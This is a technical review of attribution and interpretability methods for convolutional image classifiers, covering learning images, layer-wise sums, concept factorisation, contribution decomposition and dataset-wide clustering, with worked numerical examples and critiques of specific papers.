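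$$I_q = S(a_q)\sum_k w_{qk}\, I_k$$

Here $I_q$ is the learning image of neuron $q$, $w_{qk}$ is the weight that connects it to neuron $k$ in the layer below, and $S(a_q)$ is 1 if the activation $a_q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Dou and colleagues collect the products $S(a_q)\,w_{qk}$ for each layer in a contribution matrix. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers shows how much each one-pixel image contributes to any neuron further up.

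Suppose an image has two pixels with values 1 and 2. Its one-pixel images are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Hidden neuron 1 has weights of 2 and 1, and hidden neuron 2 has weights of −1 and 1. Their activations are 4 and 1, so both are active. The learning image of neuron 1 is (2, 2), and that of neuron 2 is (−1, 2).

The method also works for convolutional layers, because a convolution is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat from position to position. A neuron in a max-pooling layer has the same learning image as the input neuron with the largest activation.

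### What a learning image contains

Dou and colleagues do not relate their images to gradients, but a relation follows from their formulas. In a ReLU network, each pixel of a learning image equals the pixel's value $x_p$ times the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to that pixel:

$$I_q(p) = x_p\,\frac{\partial a_q}{\partial x_p}$$

To derive this, start with the first hidden layer. An active neuron there computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, so its derivative with respect to pixel $p$ is simply the weight $w_{qp}$, and its learning image has the value $w_{qp}x_p$ at that pixel. An inactive neuron has a derivative of zero and a blank image. If the equation holds for one layer, it also holds for the next, because

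$$I_q(p) = S(a_q)\sum_k w_{qk}\,x_p\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_p} = x_p\,\frac{\partial a_q}{\partial x_p}$$

where the last step is the chain rule. A learning image is therefore the neuron attribution that gradient times input produces, and backpropagation can compute it without any contribution matrices.

Several published proofs for layer-wise relevance propagation use the same reasoning, and Ancona and colleagues also work from layer to layer. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) relies on an active ReLU having a gradient of 1 and on max pooling passing the signal back only to the neuron it selected. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) adds that the gradient of such a network describes the linear operation it performs on a given image. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out a practical advantage of the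 gradient version. It involves no division, so it doesn't need the small number that relevance propagation adds to its denominators and that can distort the scores.

Learning images also share the weaknesses of gradient times input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a simple chaotic system, notes that these scores have an implicit reference value of zero. For photographs, this has the same effect as a black baseline, so black pixels are blank in every learning image.

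The images also leave out the biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, in a ReLU network without biases, the products of gradient and input add up to the output. Increasing every pixel by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its value raises the output $f(x)$ by $\epsilon f(x)$. Calculated from the gradient, the same rise is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the products, so that sum must equal $f(x)$. The learning images in the example add up to the correct activations, 4 and 1. With a bias of 1, neuron 1 would have an activation of 5, but its learning image would still be (2, 2). A neuron that is active mainly because of its bias can therefore have an almost blank image.

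Dou and colleagues say the scanner works for any network built from artificial neurons, but the equation depends on the ReLU. A sigmoid activation is always positive, so with sigmoids every $S(a_q)$ would be 1, and the learning images would describe a network without any nonlinearity.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Dou and colleagues first tried the scanner on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, and the other had three convolutional layers with ten filters each. In the fully connected network, the learning images showed the outline of the whole digit at every layer. In the convolutional network, they covered small areas in the early layers and larger ones in later layers. Filter size is enough to explain this growth, since each convolutional layer draws on a wider patch of the image than the one before, whatever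 the network has learned.

Dou and colleagues then measured the distance between each learning image and various digits. In the fully connected network, the learning images were much closer to the digit the network was processing than to unrelated digits. In the first two convolutional layers, the distances were similar. They conclude that early convolutional neurons look for fixed features, while fully connected neurons adapt to the input. But a learning image that covers the whole digit follows the digit's outline with almost any weights, because computing it involves multiplying by the pixel values. The bird's outline in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test had the same cause. A comparison with an untrained network would have shown how much of the similarity came from training.

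The output neurons gave a more striking result. For each digit, the neuron for the correct class had the learning image closest to the input. More accurate networks also had smaller distances:

| | 40% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 9.10 | 8.84 | 8.47 |
| Convolutional network | 8.91 | 8.52 | 8.35 |

Dou and colleagues take this to mean that the correct neuron is the best at restoring the input. There is a simpler explanation. The squared distance between a learning image and the input is

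$$\|I_q - x\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\sum_p x_p\,I_q(p) + \|I_q\|^2$$

In a picture of a handwritten digit, most pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). The sum in the middle is then roughly the sum of the learning image, which is the neuron's score apart from the biases. An output neuron with a high score will therefore tend to have a small distance, unless its learning image contains very large values. If high scores do usually go with small distances, the result mostly restates that the correct neuron usually has the highest score, and more often in accurate networks.

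### Adding up a layer

Dou and colleagues define a layer's learning image as the plain sum of its neurons' learning images. For a single filter, they multiply each neuron's image by that neuron's activation before adding. They tested the filter images on AlexNet and a VGG network. A later doctoral thesis, Dou (2025), *Research on the Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, identifies the VGG network as VGG16. They enlarged each channel's activations to the size of the photograph and measured what share of the filter's learning image was inside the active area. The average share fell from 0.998 in the first of five selected layers of AlexNet to 0.623 in the last, and from 0.952 to 0.538 in VGG16.

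They conclude from this that the features a layer has learned are the sum of those its neurons have learned. The test does not show that, because it measures each filter separately, not the sum over the layer. It also measures only position, so a channel that is active across the whole photograph has a share of 1 whatever its learning image looks like.

Another of their measurements is hard to explain. They compared the learning images of the two most active neurons in each channel by dividing the area the images share by the total area they cover. In the first pooling layer of VGG16, this ratio averaged 0.997. Each neuron in that layer copies the learning image of a neuron that depends on a 5 by 5 pixel patch. Two different patches share at most 20 of the 30 pixels they cover, so the ratio should normally be at most two thirds. The calculation may have counted pixels that are blank in both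 images as shared.

Blank pixels caused trouble in the thesis too. Dou found that learning images from the first layer of AlexNet had a structural similarity of 0.95 to the photographs, and attributes this to the images being almost empty. The thesis therefore proposes a new measure, the feature quantity:

$$\text{FQ} = 10^4\cdot\frac{N_{\text{background}}}{N}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{object}}}{N_f}\cdot s$$

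$N_{\text{background}}$ and $N_{\text{object}}$ are the numbers of active pixels in the background and on the object in the learning image. $N$ and $N_f$ are the corresponding numbers for the whole photograph and for the object in it, and $s$ compares the object's brightness, contrast and structure in the two pictures. Each neuron gets its highest value over a set of photographs.

A high value should mean that the neuron has learned a lot from the object. But with the formula as written, background pixels also raise the value, and a neuron that draws only on the object gets zero. In the middle and later layers of VGG16, the correlation between feature quantity and activation rose above 0.8. Some correlation is expected, because the values in a learning image add up to the neuron's activation, apart from the biases.

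An ablation experiment in the thesis is more informative. Dou sorted the neurons of each filter into groups with similar feature quantities, then switched off whole filters. The network's error increased more when the filters had many groups than when they had few. This suggests that the learning images contain some information about which filters matter, but it doesn't show that the sum of those images represents the layer.

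### Why the sum can become an ordinary heatmap

The plain sum ignores everything the network does after the layer. To explain an output $F$, it seems natural to multiply each neuron's image by the derivative of $F$ with respect to that neuron. But since a learning image is gradient times input, the chain rule leads to a result that Dou and colleagues do not discuss:

$$\sum_q \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_q}\,I_q(p) = x_p\sum_q \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_q}\,\frac{\partial a_q}{\partial x_p} = x_p\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p}$$

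The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient-times-input heatmap for the output, which does not depend on the layer. Every layer therefore gives the same picture, provided that all influence from the pixels passes through that layer.

We can check this on the small network from before. Let its output be $F = 3a_1 - 2a_2$, which is 12 − 2 = 10. The weighted sum of the learning images is 3 × (2, 2) − 2 × (−1, 2) = (8, 2). We can also compute the heatmap directly. Substituting the formulas for the two neurons gives $F = 3(2x_1 + x_2) - 2(-x_1 + x_2) = 8x_1 + x_2$ near this input. The derivatives are 8 and 1, and multiplying them by the pixel values 1 and 2 gives (8, 2) again.

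A connection that bypasses the layer breaks the equality. Suppose the output also receives $5x_1$ directly from the first pixel. The heatmap becomes (13, 2), but the sum over the hidden neurons is still (8, 2). The same happens inside a ResNet block, because the shortcut bypasses the layers there. After the network adds the shortcut back in, the sum over the neurons at that point equals the full heatmap again.

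Attribution scores give the same picture if one first divides each learning image by its neuron's activation, so that the image shows only how the activation is distributed over the pixels. When the score is gradient times activation, multiplying by it cancels the division. A score such as conductance, which takes gradients at many points between a baseline and the photograph, would generally give a different sum.

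The sum is still valid. It has the resolution of the photograph, and it can separate two neurons at the same position in the layer if they depend on different pixels. But one backward pass from the output gives the same picture without computing any learning images. The picture is also identical for an early and a late layer, so it can't show how they differ.

### What other weights keep and lose

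Learning something about a particular layer requires different weights. The table shows five possibilities for the small network. The third column shows the results after doubling the weights that feed neuron 2 and halving the weight that connects it to the output, a change that doesn't affect the output. The last column is for another class, with the score $G = a_1 + 6a_2$.

| Weight of each learning image | Sum for $F$ | Sum for $F$ after rescaling neuron 2 | Sum for $G$ |
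|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the output | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (−4, 14) |
| 1 for every neuron | (1, 4) | (0, 6) | (1, 4) |
| Activation | (7, 10) | (4, 16) | (7, 10) |
| Gradient times activation | (26, 20) | (28, 16) | (2, 20) |
| Absolute value of the derivative | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | (−4, 14) |

With equal weights, the sum is the gradient-times-input heatmap for the layer's total activation. It shows which pixels make the layer more active overall, but it is the same for every class. Rescaling a neuron also changes the sum, even when the network's outputs stay the same, so two networks that behave identically can have different equal-weight sums.

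Weighting by activation gives more influence to the neurons that respond most strongly. The sum is then the gradient-times-input heatmap for half the sum of the squared activations. DeepDream maximises the same quantity without the factor of one half, so this picture marks the pixels of the photograph that contribute to DeepDream's objective for the layer. It also does not take the class into account and depends on the scale of each neuron.

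Gradient times activation makes the result depend on the class again, but using it without first dividing by the activation counts strongly active neurons twice. The sum for $F$ then totals 46, although the output is 10, so its values no longer measure how much each pixel contributed.

Taking the absolute value of the derivative prevents the images of neurons with opposite effects from being subtracted, but it can reverse the sign of a pixel's contribution through a neuron. In the example, the first pixel lowers the activation of neuron 2, which lowers the class score, so the pixel raises the score through neuron 2. Using absolute values makes this contribution negative, and the pixel's total falls from 8 to 4.

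With any of these choices, the final picture has only one value per pixel, so it doesn't show the neurons separately. Adding up each channel on its own, as Concept Relevance Propagation does, would keep neurons in different channels apart.

### Combining attributions over an embedding

Choosing the weights is harder without a class score to supply them. Some networks instead produce an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image for later use. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, want to show in one map what such an embedding has captured. They treat each number in the embedding as a separate output and compute its attribution scores in a chosen layer. An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to inspect a map for each, so they combine the scores, first over the layer's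 channels and then over the numbers of the embedding. They then enlarge the result to the size of the image.

For four scores at one position, the table compares the mean, the mean of the absolute values, and the variance for each of the two steps.

| Scores | Mean | Mean absolute value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
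| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Positive and negative scores can cancel in the mean, but the mean absolute value is zero only if every score is zero. Bertolini and colleagues therefore recommend using the mean absolute value in both steps to find parts of the photograph that the embedding has not captured. However, it tends to highlight much of the picture.

The variance is high where the scores differ. It gives darker maps with fewer bright areas, and for scores between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed the mean. Bertolini and colleagues find that using the variance for one step and the mean absolute value for the other is good for identifying the features that dominate the embedding. Using the variance for both steps often leaves too little visible. Another risk, shown in the third row of the table, is that the variance at a position is zero both when every number in the embedding depends on it equally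 and when none of them do.

If another network later uses the embedding for a task, the chain rule applies again. Bertolini and colleagues describe the explanation of the task as a set of weights for the explanations of the embedding's numbers. They suggest using the mean in both steps, since the other two methods discard the signs. The mean also takes the least computation, because a single backward pass can compute the average gradient, while absolute values and variances need a separate pass for each number. However, a mean taken before the task is known gives every number the same weight, even if the task will use only a few of them.

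To test whether their maps reflect what a network has learned, Bertolini and colleagues compared the map for a photograph with the map for random noise. The average difference between the two, which they call the noise score, should be large if the embedding captures something meaningful. When they replaced the weights of single layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, the noise score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the network's remaining accuracy. Gradient times activation gave similar noise scores for trained and untrained networks in early layers, and the scores differed only in deeper layers. Plain gradients distinguished the two networks even in early layers.

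Bertolini and colleagues also measured how much the maps for the individual numbers of an embedding differ from each other. They set each position in a map to one if its score was above half the maximum, and to zero if it was below. The variance of such values is at most one quarter, and reaches that limit only if a position is one in exactly half of the maps. In Inception v3 and ResNet-18, the average variance was very close to the limit. They see this as a good sign, because it suggests that the numbers capture different things. But if almost every position is one in about half of the maps, the average of the maps is close to 0.5 everywhere, and the combined picture is a nearly uniform grey.

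## The case for groups of neurons and directions

A single picture of a whole layer mixes everything the layer computes, while a separate picture for each channel leaves the reader with hundreds to compare. Some researchers therefore split a layer's activations or attribution scores into a limited number of combinations and give each combination its own picture and score.

A combination can be a group of channels that tend to contribute together, or a direction, which assigns a weight to every channel. For example, a direction for dogs' faces might weight a fur channel by 2, a snout channel by 1 and all other channels by 0. Each of these two channels may also respond to bears and foxes, so neither identifies a dog's face on its own, but the two together might. If a network stores many features in this way, a picture of one channel shows only part of a feature.

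### Evidence against the single neuron

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues judge explanations by two standards. The first is completeness, which means that an explanation accurately reflects what the network does (completeness in integrated gradients is a different property). The second is that people can understand the explanation. The equation for a layer's forward pass would be perfectly complete, but hardly anyone could learn anything from it.

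They compared the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most across images, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on three photographs. Each neuron accounts for half of the variance, but the direction (1, 1) accounts for all of it.

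Dey and colleagues found that the most important components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the most important neurons, based on two measures of completeness and a user study. They conclude that neurons are a poor basis for AlexNet's representations, which are spread over many neurons. One of the two measures, explained variance, favours the components by construction, because no other set of equally many directions can capture more variance, so only the size of the gap is informative. The user study is better evidence, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that people will find components easier to understand.

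In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 481 participants. They compared single neurons in ResNet-50 and VGG16 with directions from dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe each activation vector as a mixture of a few recurring directions. A unit counted as interpretable if people could recognise a common pattern in the images that activated it most and then find the same pattern in new images. The directions were consistently more interpretable than the neurons, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when the units were directions, probably because its features line up less well with single neurons.

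Neither study shows that a network uses these directions to classify its inputs. Both kinds of direction come from activations alone, and activations can vary widely, or form a pattern that people recognise, without affecting the class score. Finding combinations that affect the output requires attribution scores as well.

### Factorising a table of attribution scores

Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Kondapaneni and colleagues used to condense hundreds of heatmaps into ten, can also group channels. Suppose a layer has four channels that respond to fur, snouts, wheels and car windows, and we add up each channel's attribution scores over all positions. The three rows of the matrix $M$ contain these totals for photographs of a dog, a car, and a dog in a car.

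$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\2&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}}_{M}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\1&3\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{H}$$

Each row of $H$ is a group. The first combines fur and snouts, and the second combines wheels and windows. Each row of $W$ gives the amount of each group in one photograph. The photograph of the dog in the car has one unit of the first group and three of the second, which gives (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3, 3) = (2, 1, 3, 3).

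Each group also gets a score. In the third photograph, the dog group contributes 2 + 1 = 3 and the car group contributes 3 + 3 = 6, which add up to the layer's total attribution of 9. To visualise a group, one can invert a row of $H$ by optimising an image, or show photographs in which the group is strong.

With real data, $WH$ only approximates $M$. Software typically starts from random values and adjusts the two matrices in turn to reduce the squared error $\|M-WH\|^2$. Attribution scores can be negative, but the matrices cannot contain negative entries, so one has to discard the negative scores, factorise them separately, or use the scores only to weight the activations.

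### Filtering activations before factorising them

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, weight the activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had factorised the activations of a single image, but those activations include everything the layer responds to, relevant or not. Herdt and Otero Baguer first remove the positions that did not support the class.

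To explain a class, the method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to that class, including misclassified images, since leaving those out could hide the reason for the mistakes. For each image, it computes DeepLIFT attribution scores in a hidden layer, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. It then averages the scores over the channels to get one score per position. It sets the activations to zero at positions with negative scores and multiplies the other activations by the score at their position. Finally, it factorises the weighted activations of all the images together into six directions, called concepts.

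Herdt and Otero Baguer illustrate each concept with the image crops whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to it. If the six concepts capture what the network uses to recognise a class, it should predict that class from an image made only of their crops. To test this, the researchers stacked the best crop for each concept into one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In a harder version, they took crops only from images that the network had assigned to other classes. The table shows how often the network predicted the intended class.

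| Network and layer | Crops from any image | Crops from other classes only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34, earlier layer | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| Robust ResNet-50, earlier layer | 22.0% | 14.0% |

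Guessing would succeed for about one class in a thousand. For "basketball", the harder test used crops from images that ResNet-50 had labelled as a balloon, a racket, a volleyball (twice), a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. ResNet-50 labelled the stacked image "basketball". Carter and colleagues relied on the same idea when they used a baseball patch to change an image's label from grey whale to shark, but people had to find that combination by hand.

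The test does not show that all six concepts matter, because one crop may be enough to produce the class. The results for the two layers are also hard to compare. Crops are 74 by 74 pixels for the last layer and 32 by 32 for the earlier one, and a larger crop can contain more of an object.

Averaging the scores over the channels brings back a problem from ordinary heatmaps. In networks P and Q, the two channels had activations of (1, 1), but their scores were (3, 1) in P and (1, 3) in Q. The average is 2 in both, so both networks get weighted activations of (2, 2), although P relies mostly on fur and Q mostly on collars. The filter removes irrelevant positions, but it does not distinguish relevant channels from irrelevant ones at the positions it keeps.

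The concepts can also fail to distinguish similar classes. The six concepts for "Alaskan malamute" looked almost the same as those for "Siberian husky" and showed a generic sled dog. The stacked malamute image failed the test; the network gave it a probability of 0.14 for malamute, 0.16 for husky and 0.37 for Eskimo dog.

Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore developed a second method that contrasts two classes. For each class, they keep the activation vectors at positions where the attribution is at least a quarter of the image's highest. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart, and weight each position by the classifier's output instead of the attribution score. The factorisation and the choice of crops stay the same. With the new concepts, the probability of "Alaskan malamute" rose to 0.50. However, each explanation covers only why the network preferred one class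 to one other, and ImageNet has about a million ordered pairs of classes.

### Contribution decomposition

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) decompose the attribution scores themselves. They run ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and compute how much each hidden neuron in selected layers contributes to the score of the network's top-ranked class. They use integrated gradients with ten steps and sum the contributions over the positions in each channel. This gives one matrix per layer, with a row for each channel and a column for each image.

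These matrices show that in every layer, contributions were concentrated on fewer channels than activations were, and more so in later layers. A few channels therefore account for most of each decision, even when many are active. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions usually also had large negative ones at other positions, but this correlation weakened with depth.

Melander and colleagues then look for modes, which are patterns of channels that contribute together. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active components. For an image whose channels have the contributions $c$, an encoder computes a loading $z_i$ for each mode and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold. The reconstruction is

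$$\hat{c} = Dz$$

where each column of $D$ is one mode. Training minimises $\|c - Dz\|^2$. The entries of $D$ cannot be negative, as in non-negative matrix factorisation, but there are three times as many modes as channels. A layer with 512 channels would have 1,536 modes, of which each image should use only a few. On average, the modes explained 85 per cent of the variance in the contributions. The same method applied to activations explained 84 per cent, so contributions are not much easier to reconstruct.

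Melander and colleagues compared the modes with the ImageNet classes. Modes from contributions correlated more strongly with single classes than modes from activations did, especially in the middle layers, and more strongly than single channels did. They point out that the autoencoder was not given the class labels. But each image's contributions are calculated for the class the network ranked highest. This gives contributions an advantage in the comparison, because activations don't depend on a choice of class.

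The interventions are stronger evidence. For each class, the researchers took the mode with the highest correlation and either removed its most heavily weighted channels or kept only those. For "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left the other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left the network able to recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, channels from contribution modes were more reliably necessary and sufficient than channels from activation modes, and fewer had to be removed to eliminate a class. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network, which may mean that the network represents classes differently from there on.

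The experiments removed whole channels, not modes. If a channel belongs to several modes, removing it disturbs all of them, so the results support the choice of channels more directly than the division into modes. The modes also cover only part of what the layer does, because Melander and colleagues kept only channels with a positive total contribution, which excludes inhibition. They first summed each channel's contributions across positions, so a channel that contributes 5 in one place and −5 in another counts as zero.

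To draw a mode, Melander and colleagues compute gradient times input but let the gradient pass only through the mode's main channels. This makes the picture specific to the mode instead of reproducing the ordinary heatmap. By their own interpretation, the maps for two modes related to "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes.

### One vector per position

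*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* starts from the vector of all channels at one position, the same unit as in an activation grid. The paper pairs each vector with its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), a map of the pixels that drove it in the given photograph.

Relevance propagation cannot produce this map directly, because its scores for single neurons do not determine a score for the vector. In the paper's example, two positions, A and B, contribute to a later vector with two channels, and each position gets one score per channel.

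| Position | Scores | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Sum of positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

By the plain sum, B matters more. By either of the other two rules, A does.

The paper instead compares vectors directly. Let $v_j$ be a vector before the ReLU and $\hat{v}_{i\to j}$ the part of it that comes from position $i$ in the layer below. The position's sharing ratio is

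$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\hat{v}_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}$$

Suppose one position supplies (2, 0) and another supplies (1, 1), for a total of (3, 1). The ratios are 6/10 and 4/10. Such ratios always add up to 1 because the parts add up to the whole vector. Repeating the calculation layer by layer, down to the pixels, gives the iERF.

This is also a rule for combining channels, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid one. In the example, the first position supplied two thirds of the first channel and none of the second. Weighting these shares in proportion to the squares of the channels' values, 9 and 1, gives 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, the same ratio as before. Channels with large values therefore get the most weight, whether or not they affect the class score. The method uses the class only at the last convolutional layer, where it weights the vectors by a score like Grad-CAM's.

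The resulting heatmaps did well in tests on 752 images. One test zeroed 200 random pixels and checked whether their heatmap scores predicted the fall in the class score. The correlation was 0.206 for VGG16 and 0.142 for ResNet-50, against 0.199 and 0.135 for the best competing method. These figures are for maps of 28 by 28 squares. For full-resolution maps, the correlations were only 0.069 and 0.082.

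A vector can still contain several features, so the paper goes on to split it into concepts. From each of 50,000 images, it samples one vector, favouring positions that contributed more to the output. A clustering method sorts the vectors into groups, and the average of each group becomes a concept. Any new vector $x$ is then approximately

$$x \approx \sum_j u_j v_j$$

where the $v_j$ are the concepts and most of the coefficients $u_j$ are zero. Attribution methods can score the coefficients just as they score neurons.

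The paper uses these scores to draw a graph of how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next. To choose an attribution method for the links, it removed concepts in order of their scores and measured how quickly a later concept weakened. Over 100 images, integrated gradients identified the influential concepts best. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph contained one route from the lower half of the photograph, through concepts of striped cats, to "tiger cat", and another from the upper half to "boxer". A heatmap for each class could show the two regions, but not the intermediate concepts. The paper did not test whether blocking the route to "boxer" would correct the label.

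### Graphs of classes and clusters of photographs

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) had earlier built Summit, a system that draws a graph for a whole class instead of a single photograph. The graph's vertices are channels of GoogLeNet, and its links show which channels in one layer feed those in the next. Summit draws each channel as a feature visualisation, so the user sees a network of small pictures.

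To choose the channels, Summit records each channel's largest activation for every image. It then selects the most active channels in each image, up to 3 per cent of the layer's total, and counts how often it selects each channel for a class. For the links, it calculates what each earlier channel contributes to a later one at every position, takes the maximum, and counts the five strongest links into each channel. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, combines the two sets of counts into one importance score per channel, and Summit keeps the highest-ranking channels in each layer.

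For "tench", a freshwater fish, the graph includes a channel that Hohman and colleagues describe as "hands holding fish", with links from channels for scales, people and fish. In one late layer, the graph for "strawberry" has a few large vertices, while the graph for "drum" has many small ones, which suggests that the network recognises drums from a combination of several objects.

Hohman and colleagues call the result an attribution graph, although the calculation doesn't measure a channel's effect on the class score. A channel that detects hands would appear in the tench graph if most tench photographs showed hands, even if hands had no effect on the tench score. The links measure only a channel's effect on the next layer. Summit takes the maximum of these effects, which favours excitation, so a channel that mainly inhibits others is unlikely to appear.

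One can group photographs instead of channels. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents three programs for this purpose. Zennit computes the attribution scores, mainly by layer-wise relevance propagation. CoRelAy sorts the photographs into groups with similar scores. ViRelAy displays the groups with their heatmaps and lets users bookmark and share what they find.

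The main procedure is Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It connects photographs with similar attributions in a graph, then finds clusters using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Each cluster may correspond to a different way the network reaches the same label. If a network recognised some horses by their shape and others by a watermark, the two kinds of photograph should form separate clusters. Anders and colleagues report that researchers have used the software to find systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet.

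Clustering reduces the number of heatmaps a person has to inspect, but each cluster still needs an interpretation. If the scores are for individual pixels, photographs with the same watermark in different corners may end up in different clusters. Summing each channel's scores over all positions would avoid this, but the sums would not show where the watermark was.

### The choices behind a decomposition

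All these methods require the analyst to decide how finely to divide the layer. Herdt and Otero Baguer use six concepts per class. Melander and colleagues use three modes per channel, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* uses eight concepts per channel, or 4,096 for a layer with 512 channels. Each image involves only a few of these concepts, but the full set is larger than the set of channels it was meant to improve on.

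The earlier dog and car example shows why the number of groups matters. With one group instead of two, the factorisation would have to merge the dog and car channels. With three, it could give each photograph its own group, which would reproduce the scores exactly without explaining anything.

Even with the right number of groups, the groups may not be unique. Suppose we have only two photographs of dogs in cars, with scores of (4, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 3). The dog group and the car group still reproduce both rows exactly, but so do two groups that are copies of the rows. Which solution the software finds can depend on its random starting values.

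Different methods also find different directions in the same activations. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested four methods on an artificial layer of edge detectors known to differ only in the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle. Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding found none of them.

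Dey and colleagues found that independent component analysis recovered all seven properties they expected from earlier work in the first layer of GoogLeNet, while principal component analysis missed two. They identified the properties by looking at optimised images and warn that people tend to see what they expect. Interpreting one direction took them about two minutes, which adds up in layers with hundreds of channels. The test does not rule out non-negative matrix factorisation for other purposes, since a gradual change in angle is a different kind of structure from a group of parts such as fur and snouts.

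*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* compared three methods by how well they reconstruct ResNet-50's activation vectors. In the six earlier layers tested, clustering had the smallest errors, between 37 and 69 per cent of the vectors' length. The sparse autoencoder's errors were between 125 and 190 per cent, so replacing every vector with zeros would have been more accurate. In the last two layers, the autoencoder was the most accurate of the three. The paper uses clustering to trace concepts through ResNet-50 but sparse autoencoders to find features with a single meaning in another type of network.

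Melander and colleagues varied their autoencoder's settings more systematically. Different random starting values gave nearly identical results, but a dictionary with only as many modes as channels was less stable in later layers. With more modes, more of them correlated with a class, but the extra modes were largely redundant. For the class "black widow", the number of related modes changed with the settings, but their sum stayed almost the same. The set of channels that supports a class therefore seems more stable than its division into modes.

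## Whether a whole-layer picture tells different behaviours apart

The full list of a layer's attribution scores contains more information than a heatmap. In the two-channel example, networks P and Q had the same heatmap but different scores, (3, 1) and (1, 3). A picture made from these scores may still not show the difference, because it is also a summary and can lose the same information in another way.

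There is evidence that the list of a layer's neuron attributions can reveal a hidden mechanism. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) studies trojans, which are faults deliberately trained into a network so that a trigger, such as a sticker, produces the wrong label. The paper computes how much each neuron in the penultimate layer contributes to different classes. The small group of neurons that causes the trojan behaviour had high scores even on photographs without the trigger, and the scores from this one layer were enough to detect networks with a trojan. But the method uses the numbers, so nobody had to recognise the trigger in a picture of the layer.

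### Different scores, same picture

A constructed example, not taken from any published paper, shows how a picture can fail. An image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and a linear layer with three neurons computes $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. We optimise one image for the target scores (1, 1, 0) and another for (0, 0, 1), each time maximising the dot product of the activations and the target:

$$(a,\; b,\; a+b)\cdot(1,1,0) = a+b, \qquad (a,\; b,\; a+b)\cdot(0,0,1) = a+b$$

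The two objectives are identical, so both move the image in the direction (1, 1) and produce the same picture. Minimising the squared distance instead also gives the same image for both targets, (1/3, 1/3), and adding a cosine factor also leads to the same direction.

Networks with such scores can behave differently, although one could object that the targets mean the same thing because the third neuron is the sum of the other two. Suppose the three neurons are three channels at the same position, and the photograph is (1, 2), which gives activations of 1, 2 and 3. Network U adds the first activation to half of the second, while network V takes two thirds of the third.

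| | Network U | Network V |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | $a + b/2 = 2$ | $2(a+b)/3 = 2$ |
| Gradient times activation for the three neurons | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Layer heatmap | 2 | 2 |
| Direction of the whole-layer picture | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input for the two pixels | (1, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Class score without pixel $b$ | 1 | 0.67 |

Neither the layer heatmap nor the whole-layer picture distinguishes network U from network V, although V depends more on pixel $b$ than U does. An ordinary pixel heatmap does distinguish them.

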